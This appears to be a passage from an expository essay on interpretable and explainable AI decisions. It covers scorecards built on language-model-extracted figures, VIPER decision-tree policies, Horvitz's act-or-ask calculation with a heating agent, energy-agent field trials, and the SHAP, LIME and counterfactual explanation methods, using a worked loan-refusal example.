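The most accurate interpretable models can also be hard to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect and found an average of 2,278 table cells in an EBM, compared with 1,674 end points in XGBoost's trees. The EBM's cells are easier to read, though, because they form curves that a person can plot. Three compact methods, two of them Krishnamoorthy's own, needed only about 135 parts, but their AUC was up to 0.01 lower.

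Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company could now often avoid the ban by pointing to a small gain in accuracy. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This looks more useful today, because regulators and customers could then judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

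### Let the model read and the rules decide

A single pixel or word has little meaning by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but she disputes the common objection that images and language need opaque models. She describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a new image with typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A user can see which parts the network matched but may still not know why two patches count as alike, because the network learned its measure of similarity from data.

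For text, an operator can separate reading from deciding. Suppose that a lender's language model reads an applicant's bank statements, payslips and employment letter, and extracts three figures. These are *d*, monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, *m*, the number of missed payments, and *t*, the number of months in the current job. A scorecard then calculates

z = −3 + 5d + 0.6m − 0.04t.

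Here z is the log-odds of default, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is 30% or more.

One applicant pays €750 a month on debts out of an income of €2,000, has missed two payments and has been in the job for ten months. So d = 0.375, m = 2 and t = 10, which gives

z = −3 + 1.875 + 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.325.

The risk is 42%, and the lender refuses the loan.

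If the lender discloses the formula, the three figures and the 30% limit, the applicant can redo the calculation and compare the figures with her own documents. Suppose she finds that the language model counted one missed payment twice because it appeared on two statements. With m = 1, z falls to −0.925 and the risk to 28%, so she should get the loan. Any explanation that the lender computes from the scorecard can be faithful to this part of the decision, because the scorecard turned the figures into a refusal.

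The extraction remains opaque. The applicant cannot see why the model counted the payment twice, or whether it makes the same mistake with other people's statements. It might also use income after tax for one applicant and before tax for another. Still, she can use her bank statements to prove a figure wrong without understanding the model. The lender can make this easier by storing the passage each figure came from and showing her the figures before applying the scorecard.

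This safeguard works only if the model extracts facts. If the lender asked it to rate the applicant's "financial responsibility" from 0 to 10 and gave that rating a weight in the scorecard, the opaque model would again be making most of the decision. The applicant could still redo the sum, but she would have no document to prove the rating wrong.

The scorecard can be wrong too. The weight of 0.6 means that each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.8, whether the applicant was careless or in hospital. But a reviewer can see that the formula leaves out illness, and can take an applicant's illness into account.

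Recent experiments suggest that this division of labour can also improve accuracy. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model that judged credit applicants directly did little better than chance. It labelled 81% of the test set as at risk, when the true share was half. In the alternative approach, the language model developed ten yes-or-no features in plain language, with thresholds that a credit officer can check against a report. A logistic regression then used these features to make predictions, which did not lean heavily towards either outcome.

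The rules can be very simple. *Rule Forest* (Koyluoglu, Ternasky and Alican, 2025) uses a language model to write yes-or-no questions for tasks such as predicting which crowdfunded loans will fail to attract funding. Its scorecard weights every question equally and was as accurate, within the noise, as a version that learned a separate weight for each.

A language model can also write the decision rules in advance. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes a system that does this and that matched or beat an established rule-learning program on tabular data. If the rules use only figures that the lender already holds, no opaque model is involved in individual decisions. People can read, test and edit the rules before anyone applies for a loan, so it matters less that they cannot follow how the model wrote the rules.

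### Copy the black box into a decision tree

A scorecard suits a single decision, but an agent that controls a machine or plays a game makes a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. The agent's policy is the rule that selects its action in each situation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action.

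VIPER starts with a network that already performs well and repeats four steps:

1. In the first round, the network plays several games, and VIPER records the states it reaches. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. VIPER labels each state with the action the network would choose there, and adds the results to those from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new training set from this collection, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
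4. It trains a new decision tree on that set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided. If VIPER recorded only the network's games, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

The cost of a wrong action in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every action after that. V(s) is the total if the network chooses this action too, and the minimum is over all available actions. For example, a game might give one point for every moment the ball stays in play, with 200 moments left. If the ball is far away, even the worst move might lose only one point, so the weight is 1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move loses all 200 points, so VIPER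 draws that state 200 times as often. The tree can then be small, because it doesn't have to copy the network's choices where they hardly matter.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (tests and end points) that achieved a perfect score, as the network had. An earlier method, DAgger, which does not weight states in this way, needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER's tree used seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, rather than the screen image, so this method also needs other software to extract those numbers from the image.

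Trees are also easier to verify than neural networks. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues combined its rules with the equations of the ball's motion and used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The program found one that the tests had not caught. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. A neural network has no single place to insert a correction, but the researchers could add a node at the top of the tree that forces a safer move in that situation. They then proved that the new tree never loses in their model of the game.

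A tree's readability depends on its size. A three-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can list the rules behind any one action of a VIPER tree but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. A large tree may therefore explain individual actions without making its overall behaviour clear. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

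The operator also has to deploy the tree in place of the network, so that the tree's rules are the real reasons for each action. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only illustrates them, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies wherever the two disagree.

### Narrow the actions of a general-purpose agent

None of these methods can fully replace a general-purpose language agent. A scorecard answers one question from a fixed list of inputs, and VIPER needs a defined set of states and actions as well as a measure of success. Someone who asks an agent to answer a complaint, reorganise a trip or repair a program supplies none of these.

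The operator can still limit what the agent does. The language model proposes an action, and ordinary software checks it against written rules before carrying it out. A customer-service agent might be allowed to look up any order but refund no more than €50. The software would block a €500 refund whatever reasons the model gave for it. The rules can require a person's approval for actions that are too risky to allow freely but too useful to forbid.

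Such limits make clear what the agent may do, but not why it chooses one permitted action over another. A customer can learn that the agent may refund up to €50 and still not know why she received €20. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. The credit agent that keeps asking for one more payslip never takes a forbidden step, so the lender needs a rule about the whole sequence, such as sending the file to a loan officer after two requests. Every such rule gives people more work, and an agent with very few permitted actions may not be worth deploying.

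The lender can choose a different method for each of the agent's decisions. The scorecard can determine refusals and interest rates, using figures that the language model extracts. Checking whether an identity photo matches the applicant's face probably requires an opaque image model, so the software can let that model refer an application to a loan officer but never reject one. The language model can also write the letters to applicants, as long as the decision stated in each letter comes from the scorecard or the loan officer.

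## Choose whether to act, tell or ask

Once an agent has made a prediction, it can do nothing, act silently, act and tell someone, or ask first. For example, an agent that controls a home's heating might predict each morning whether the house will be empty. If it does nothing, it wastes fuel on the days when everyone is out. If it turns the heating off silently, it interrupts nobody, but a person who has stayed at home gets cold and may not know why. If it tells that person, they can turn the heating back on. If it asks first, it can prevent the mistake, but it interrupts the user even when the prediction is right.

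The best option depends on how likely the prediction is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would disturb the user.

### What a notice should contain

A useful notice gives the prediction, how sure the agent is, the data behind the prediction, what the agent will do and how to stop it. At 8:45 the heating agent might send this text:

> There is a 97% chance that the house will be empty from 9:00 to 17:00 today. The front door last opened at 8:40, and your calendar shows a day at the office. The heating will turn off at 9:00. Reply ON to keep it running.

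A user who reads that the agent relied on the door and the calendar can tell that it has no information about a visiting grandmother. The stated time shows how long the user has to object, and the reply option saves them from hunting for a settings page. Predictions about a person's character or prospects need fuller reasons, and a request for approval needs more information on the screen.

### When "97% likely" can be believed

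A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. If the agent predicts an 80% chance that the house will be empty on each of 50 days, someone should be at home on about 10 of them, though chance alone could easily make that 7 or 13. But if someone is at home on 20, the agent's "80%" means about 60%, and it should adjust its figures.

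Calibration is different from accuracy. If a house is empty on 70% of days, an agent that every morning predicts a 70% chance of it being empty is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell which days the house will be empty.

To check calibration, the operator has to find out what happened after each decision. If a heating agent acts silently, the operator may learn of a mistake only when someone complains, so the agent's record can look better than its performance. Very high figures are especially hard to check. An agent that makes one decision a day and is right 99.8% of the time makes one mistake every 500 days on average, so a year without a mistake would not prove the figure.

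Language models add another difficulty because they can express confidence in words as well as numbers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which language models were often overconfident and phrases such as "obviously" were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. An operator should therefore base the figure in a notice on the agent's past results, not on the model's own wording.

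### The act-or-ask calculation

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that a program should choose between doing nothing, asking the user and acting by picking the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. His example, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

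Suppose that the heating agent gains 1 by switching off in an empty house and loses 5 by switching off in an occupied one, and that a question costs 0.2. If p is the probability that the house is empty, the three options are worth:

- do nothing: 0
- ask: p × 1 − 0.2 = p − 0.2
- act: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

The value of asking is calculated for a user who answers correctly. The agent then switches off only if the house is empty, and asking subtracts 0.2 from the value either way.

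Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 20%. Acting is better than asking when 6p − 5 is greater than p − 0.2, or when p is above 96%. The agent should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 96%, and act above 96%. At 90%, for example, asking is worth 0.7 and acting is worth 0.4.

The limits move when the costs change.

| Situation | Cost of a question | Cost of a mistake | Ask above | Act above |
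|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.2 | 5 | 20% | 96% |
| User is in a meeting | 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| User is asleep after a night shift | 0.9 | 5 | Never | 83% |
| A mistake could do permanent harm | 0.2 | 100 | 20% | 99.8% |

As questions become more of a burden, the agent should ask less often, though it will then miss more savings and make more mistakes. When a mistake cannot be undone, such as when a frail person could fall ill in a cold house, the agent should ask in almost every case where it would otherwise act. The lower limit stays at 20%, because a correct answer prevents the mistake however serious it would have been.

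Poor calibration matters most near these limits. If the agent reports a 97% chance that the house is empty, it acts, for an expected gain of 0.82. But if the house is empty on only 80% of such days, acting loses 0.2 on average, while asking would gain 0.6.

Horvitz's rule has no separate option for acting and telling, but one is easy to add. Suppose a notice subtracts 0.05 from the value of acting but lets an occupant turn the heating back on soon enough to cut the loss from 5 to 2. Acting with a notice is then worth 3p − 2.05, which makes it the best option when p is between 92.5% and about 98%. Asking is better below that range, and acting silently is better above it. If half of the notices go unread, the average loss rises to 3.5 and the range shrinks to between about 96% and 97%. A notice that arrives after an irreversible action does not reduce the loss.

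The agent can also take a smaller step. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. A heating agent that is unsure whether anyone is home could lower the temperature by only two degrees, which saves less fuel but does little harm if someone is there.

Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two limits themselves, and pointed out that any such limit implies a judgment about how the harm of a wrong action compares with the benefit of a correct one. A platform that closes accounts at a 90% probability of fraud is in effect treating a wrongful closure as nine times as bad as a correct closure is good. If it considered a wrongful closure 100 times as bad, it would need a probability of about 99%. The calculation doesn't determine whose losses to count, and an operator that counts only its own will act too readily.

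### What households accepted

Between 2014 and 2016, Alper Alan, Enrico Costanza, Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues published field trials in which British households used energy agents at home. In *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015), the agent predicted each day which electricity tariff would be cheapest the next day. The tariffs were simulated, but the electricity use was real. The researchers gave each participant a budget, deducted the daily cost and paid out whatever remained as a shopping voucher, so a bad choice meant a smaller voucher.

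Participants could choose one of three settings and change their choice at any time. Under the default, the agent texted a suggestion and switched only if the participant replied "Yes". Under the second, it switched and then sent a text. Under the third, it switched without sending one.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
| Length | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Used "act and tell" | 5 | 4 |
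| Used "act silently" | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestions sent by text | 15 | 139 |
| Suggestions accepted by text | 66% | 38% |

Nobody chose to let the agent act silently, even though its regular reports would still have shown which tariff it had used. One participant, Greta, said she wanted to know about any change. People seem to value being told for its own sake, and the calculation above leaves this out.

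Participants disagreed with the agent less than the fall in acceptance to 38% suggests. In the second trial they also changed tariffs 59 times on the website, and 49 of those changes followed the agent's suggestion. Keeping control did not lead to better choices overall. The agent's suggestions were right on 65% of days, and the tariffs participants ended up with were right on 61%. Participants did better when they told the agent about their plans, such as a day away or a load of laundry. They entered their own forecasts 110 times, and 85 of these (77%) led to the right tariff. Asking users for a fact the agent lacks may therefore be more useful than asking for a yes or no.

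Most participants blamed themselves for wrong choices. "I think it was always my fault," said one, who had started to trust the machine more than himself. Alan and colleagues see this self-blame as promising, because people who feel responsible may keep using a system despite its mistakes. It also benefits an operator whose agent is wrong a third of the time. The trials were small, the participants were mostly well educated, and a university ran the agent. All participants in the first trial said they distrusted energy companies, so they might have been less willing to delegate to an agent run by one.

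In the later study, *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016), the thermostat's decisions affected people's comfort as well as their money. For four weeks, 30 households heated their homes with a thermostat that responded to energy prices, which changed every half hour. Ten households set the temperature for each price level themselves, and the other 20 had one of two designs that learned their preferences. None of the thermostats asked for approval before each change. The researchers interviewed participants from 26 households, who were happy with this, one man as long as it was "very straightforward for me to override". The researchers found no significant differences in how people used the three designs, but with only ten households per design, they could have detected only large differences.

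Several people thought the thermostat was learning to match temperatures to times of day, when it was actually matching them to prices. One woman came home to an overheated house and worked out that the thermostat must have learned to heat it at that price. If a notice had given the price and the temperature it triggered, she would not have had to guess. The researchers suggest that such systems should regularly tell people what they have learned.

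### Newer assistants that act unprompted

Language models let systems offer unprompted help with far more than schedules and heating, but researchers still use Horvitz's trade-off. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026), for instance, describes a shop assistant system that chooses among five responses to a customer, including holding back.

Much of the recent evidence concerns timing. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional programmers over five working days. An AI assistant offered to improve their code at three moments, and they could open, dismiss or ignore each offer. They opened 52% of the 155 offers that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work. Of the 39 offers that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One programmer compared these offers to advertising. In earlier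 sessions, programmers had objected when the assistant opened its chat window without asking, so the researchers replaced this with a small prompt.

The programmers did not necessarily trust the offers they opened. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

An assistant can also work well when it rarely interrupts. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) tested a tutor that interrupted only when it found evidence of an error. Only 4% of its analyses led to a message, and eight of the 40 learners never received one. The others received about four each and found them supportive. This may be because the messages were few, or because they followed mistakes, when a learner has more use for a message than after merely pausing.

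Vague questions can also make an assistant less useful. Some of the 20 participants in *ProAgent* (2025), a study of an assistant for daily life, found this with rival systems, which often asked whether the user needed help without offering anything specific. "Shall I switch off the heating at 9:00?" is easier to answer than "Do you need help with the heating?" *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns that frequent confirmation can interrupt the task, and suggests matching the question to both the system's uncertainty and the consequences of the action. If the glasses cannot identify an object, they may only need another look at it, but operating a connected device may require the wearer's explicit permission.

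### How much to disclose

More detail does not always make people trust a system more. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this with 103 learners who graded one another's essays in an online course. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third saw the final grade, the description, the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

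Among learners whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the description and 2.77 with everything. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of detail made no significant difference to trust. This suggests that an explanation matters most when a decision disappoints someone.

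This does not mean that operators should withhold the details. The description that raised trust mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have evaluated. Those who saw the original grades had more evidence, and some may have had good reason to trust the system less. The groups were also small. For a notice, it is safer to keep the first message short and put the full data one click away. The tariff trials support this because participants liked brief texts but also visited a page that compared past predictions with actual outcomes.

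Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and measured whether they answered correctly, which is more useful than measuring trust. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the system's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

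The researchers had added the doubts at random, so the doubts did not show which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was so often wrong and participants could look things up elsewhere. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random doubts could lead people to reject good answers.

The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain", though few writers would intend such a difference. Giving the probability as a number avoids this ambiguity, but many people misread probabilities, so a notice could also give a count, such as "right on 29 of the last 30 similar days".

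Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This is a reason to include the data behind a prediction in a notice, such as a calendar entry, because the user can check it more easily than an argument.

### Unread notices and people nobody tells

Even a well-written notice may not reach people in time. One participant in the tariff trials, Gonca, sometimes saw the agent's message after the 9 p.m. deadline for changing tariffs, so she put off her laundry to suit the tariff it had chosen. Another had no mobile phone and heard the texts read aloud on his landline. An operator should therefore decide what happens if nobody responds. LookOut withdrew its question after a while and did nothing, which is a sensible default when waiting does little harm.

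Notices also tend to go only to the user. In the tariff trials, 16 of the 22 participants lived with other people, but the researchers interviewed only one person in each household. Alisa said forecasting was difficult because it depended on other people's decisions, and described a day when her flatmates ran several loads of washing. The agent's predictions were affected by what her flatmates did, and its choices could have changed their bills if the tariffs had been real.

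Asking can fail for the same reason. A father at work may confirm that the house is empty because he doesn't know that his daughter has come home ill. The calculation treats his answer as correct, so it overestimates the value of asking. The heating agent could also show its notice on the hall thermostat, with a button to keep the heating on, so that the daughter can correct the mistake without an account or her father's phone.

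## Give reasons for a prediction about a person

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know which facts counted against her and what would have had to be different for her to get it. Feature attribution addresses the first question by scoring how much each input contributed to the prediction. For the second, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

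The lender's scorecard, z = −3 + 5d + 0.6m − 0.04t, is a useful test case for both because anyone can check the answers against it. It used the applicant's debt ratio (d), missed payments (m) and months in her job (t) to estimate her risk of default at 42%, above the lender's 30% limit.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used attribution method. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group.

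The calculation starts from that average and fills in the applicant's own values one feature at a time, recording how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features are already in place, so the method averages over every possible order. In symbols, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. In the usual version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With three features, that fraction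 is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one feature and 1/3 when it has two.

The order matters when features interact. Suppose the lender added a penalty of 0.6 for applicants who have both missed at least two payments and spent less than a year in their job, and nobody in the comparison group meets either condition. The penalty then appears only once both of the applicant's values are in place, so the whole 0.6 goes to whichever value is added second. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.3.

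Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature a share of the prediction and add the shares up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must account for the whole prediction, a missing feature must receive nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These conditions determine how to divide the total, but not which comparison group to use.

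Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because 20 features form about a million sets. Software usually estimates the shares from a sample, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different reasons. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), some of this variation remains even with better estimation methods, and it can occur in high-confidence predictions.

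### How the comparison group changes the reasons

For a scorecard, the Shapley formula for a feature's share reduces to the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The table compares the applicant first with all applicants and then with a younger group, whose members have typically spent less time in their jobs and owe less. The averages are invented, and the shares are in units of z.

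| Feature | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Share | Average, younger applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Months in the job | 10 | 30 | 0.8 | 14 | 0.16 |
| Debt payments ÷ income | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Total | | | 2.325 | | 1.935 |

Missed payments are the first reason in both comparisons, but the second reason changes from her short time in the job to her debts. The scorecard, her data and the decision are the same in both. If her refusal letter listed two reasons, the second would therefore depend on a choice of comparison that she never sees.

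Both lists are correct. The first explains why her risk is higher than the average applicant's, and the second why it is higher than the average younger applicant's. If an applicant wants to know why she was refused when others were accepted, the natural comparison is with accepted applicants. The lender should choose the comparison group before seeing the results, use it for everyone and name it in the letter.

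A share is also easy to mistake for advice. Her time in the job has a share of 0.8, so it raises her risk compared with the average applicant. But staying longer would lower her risk, because each extra month lowers z by 0.04.

### What LIME does differently

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. LIME approximates the black box near one case with a simpler model. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each one to get a score, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a short linear formula to the scores.

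More exactly, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

In this formula, z is an altered copy, f is the black box and π(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features that g may use.

Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP can use the same kind of fitting, but only with a particular set of weights. LIME uses weights chosen by judgment, so its results are not generally Shapley values and need not add up to the prediction. Fitting z this way without a complexity penalty would recover the scorecard's weights of 5, 0.6 and −0.04. These are slopes, which show how the score would respond to small changes in each input. They can't be ranked without choosing units, because −0.04 per month is the same as −0.48 per year.

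LIME has helped find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that in one case the classifier relied on words from the message's header, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME works poorly where the black box's output changes direction sharply even close to the case, because no straight line fits well there. Its results also depend on which random copies it generates. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

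### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced a different result. To find it, they search for an altered person x′ who solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real person, x′ is the altered person, f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and d is the distance between x and x′. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

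The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical person is from the median. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

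The formula can't use the median absolute deviation for missed payments if more than half of all applicants have never missed one, because the deviation is then zero. The lender has to choose another scale. Suppose it treats one missed payment, 12 months in the job and 0.1 in the debt ratio as equally large changes. The applicant's nearest route to approval is then one fewer missed payment, at a distance of 1. Lower debts have a distance of 1.05 and a longer time in the job has 1.17, so a slightly different scale could put another change first.

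Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The simplest distance produced impossible people, including some whose race was 0.3 when only 0 and 1 had a meaning. After the researchers corrected this and used the distance above, one result was that the network would predict an average grade for a student if the student had a higher exam score and were white. This shows that the prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction doesn't depend on race, since it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

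### Changes that the applicant can make

The scorecard would have approved the applicant after any one of these changes, with everything else the same.

| Change | New risk | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 28% | Correct the record if it is wrong |
| Debt payments of €540 a month instead of €750 | Just under 30% | Repay or refinance some of the debt |
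| 24 months in the job instead of 10 | 29% | Wait 14 months |
| Income of €2,780 a month instead of €2,000 | Just under 30% | Earn more without changing jobs |

The first is the nearest, but it helps her only if the record is wrong. Wachter and colleagues say that one of the main uses of counterfactuals is to check for such errors.

She could lower her debt payments, but doing so may not be wise. Spreading the same debt over more years would reduce the monthly payment and improve her score, but might cost her more interest. She could also combine changes, since payments of €650 would be low enough after seven more months in the job. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) gives a method for dividing the effect of such a combination among the features. Here, the longer time in the job would lower z by 0.28 and the smaller payments would lower it by 0.25.

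The last row assumes that she stays in the same job. If she moves to a better-paid one, her time in the job goes back to zero, and she needs about €3,940 a month instead of €2,780. Wachter and colleagues' method misses this because it treats features as independent. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for finding data errors, and that an accurate causal model would be hard to build and explain. The assumption is much riskier for advice about what to do next, known as recourse.

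Causal models may not solve the problem either. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) considers cases where the data show that two features are related but not which one affects the other. If a person can change only one of them, there may be no action that works whichever way the effect runs. An honest lender would then say that it doesn't know what would help.

Advice can also become outdated, because a lender may replace its model while the applicant is waiting for her 24 months. *ElliCE* (2026) therefore looks for changes that would satisfy every model in the Rashomon set, the set of similarly accurate models. For one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, the nearest such change was to wait ten years. The method could find a more practical answer when the researchers barred it from changing age, sex and foreign-worker status. A lender could instead promise to honour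 its advice for a fixed period. This would be simpler for the applicant and would place the risk of a model change on the lender, which controls the model.

### When methods disagree

With a real black-box model, there is no formula to check explanations against, and different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

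The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on images when both used image patches as features.

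Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations disagreed, people who could choose SHAP did so about two-thirds of the time. Popularity is a poor reason to trust a method, and a company could likewise choose whichever explanation suited it.

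Some disagreements between methods are less serious than they look. SHAP and LIME give different numbers for the scorecard, but both are correct because SHAP gives shares and LIME gives slopes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the comparison group and how the method alters the data. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to differences in how methods handle interactions and correlated features. It divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations matter less, so the methods agree more closely within each region.

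When different methods agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one method. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that three methods showed similar patterns for the length and size of a loan in the German credit data. But agreement cannot show that a reason is correct, since methods that rely on the same assumption can all be wrong in the same way.

Changing the model can also change the reasons given for a prediction, even if the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows this for SHAP by comparing models that make the same predictions. The problem is worst when two features carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank income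 as the most important feature in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that this instability is unavoidable. If features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They propose averaging each feature's importance score across at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. The theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole model, so it applies less directly to a letter about one person.

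That average describes 25 models, however, and a lender that uses only one of them must still give the applicant the reasons for that model's prediction. The lender could avoid the mismatch by basing its decision on the average output of all 25. The applicant's Shapley values for the average output are the average of her Shapley values for each model, so the stable explanation would also be faithful.

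*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a different theorem, about what a reader can learn from the shares for a single model. It applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the comparison group's average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions.

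The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the person's own, and some of the comparison group lie outside the range in question.
- The possible models are varied enough to behave in either of two ways near the person while following simple bent lines (piecewise linear functions) elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

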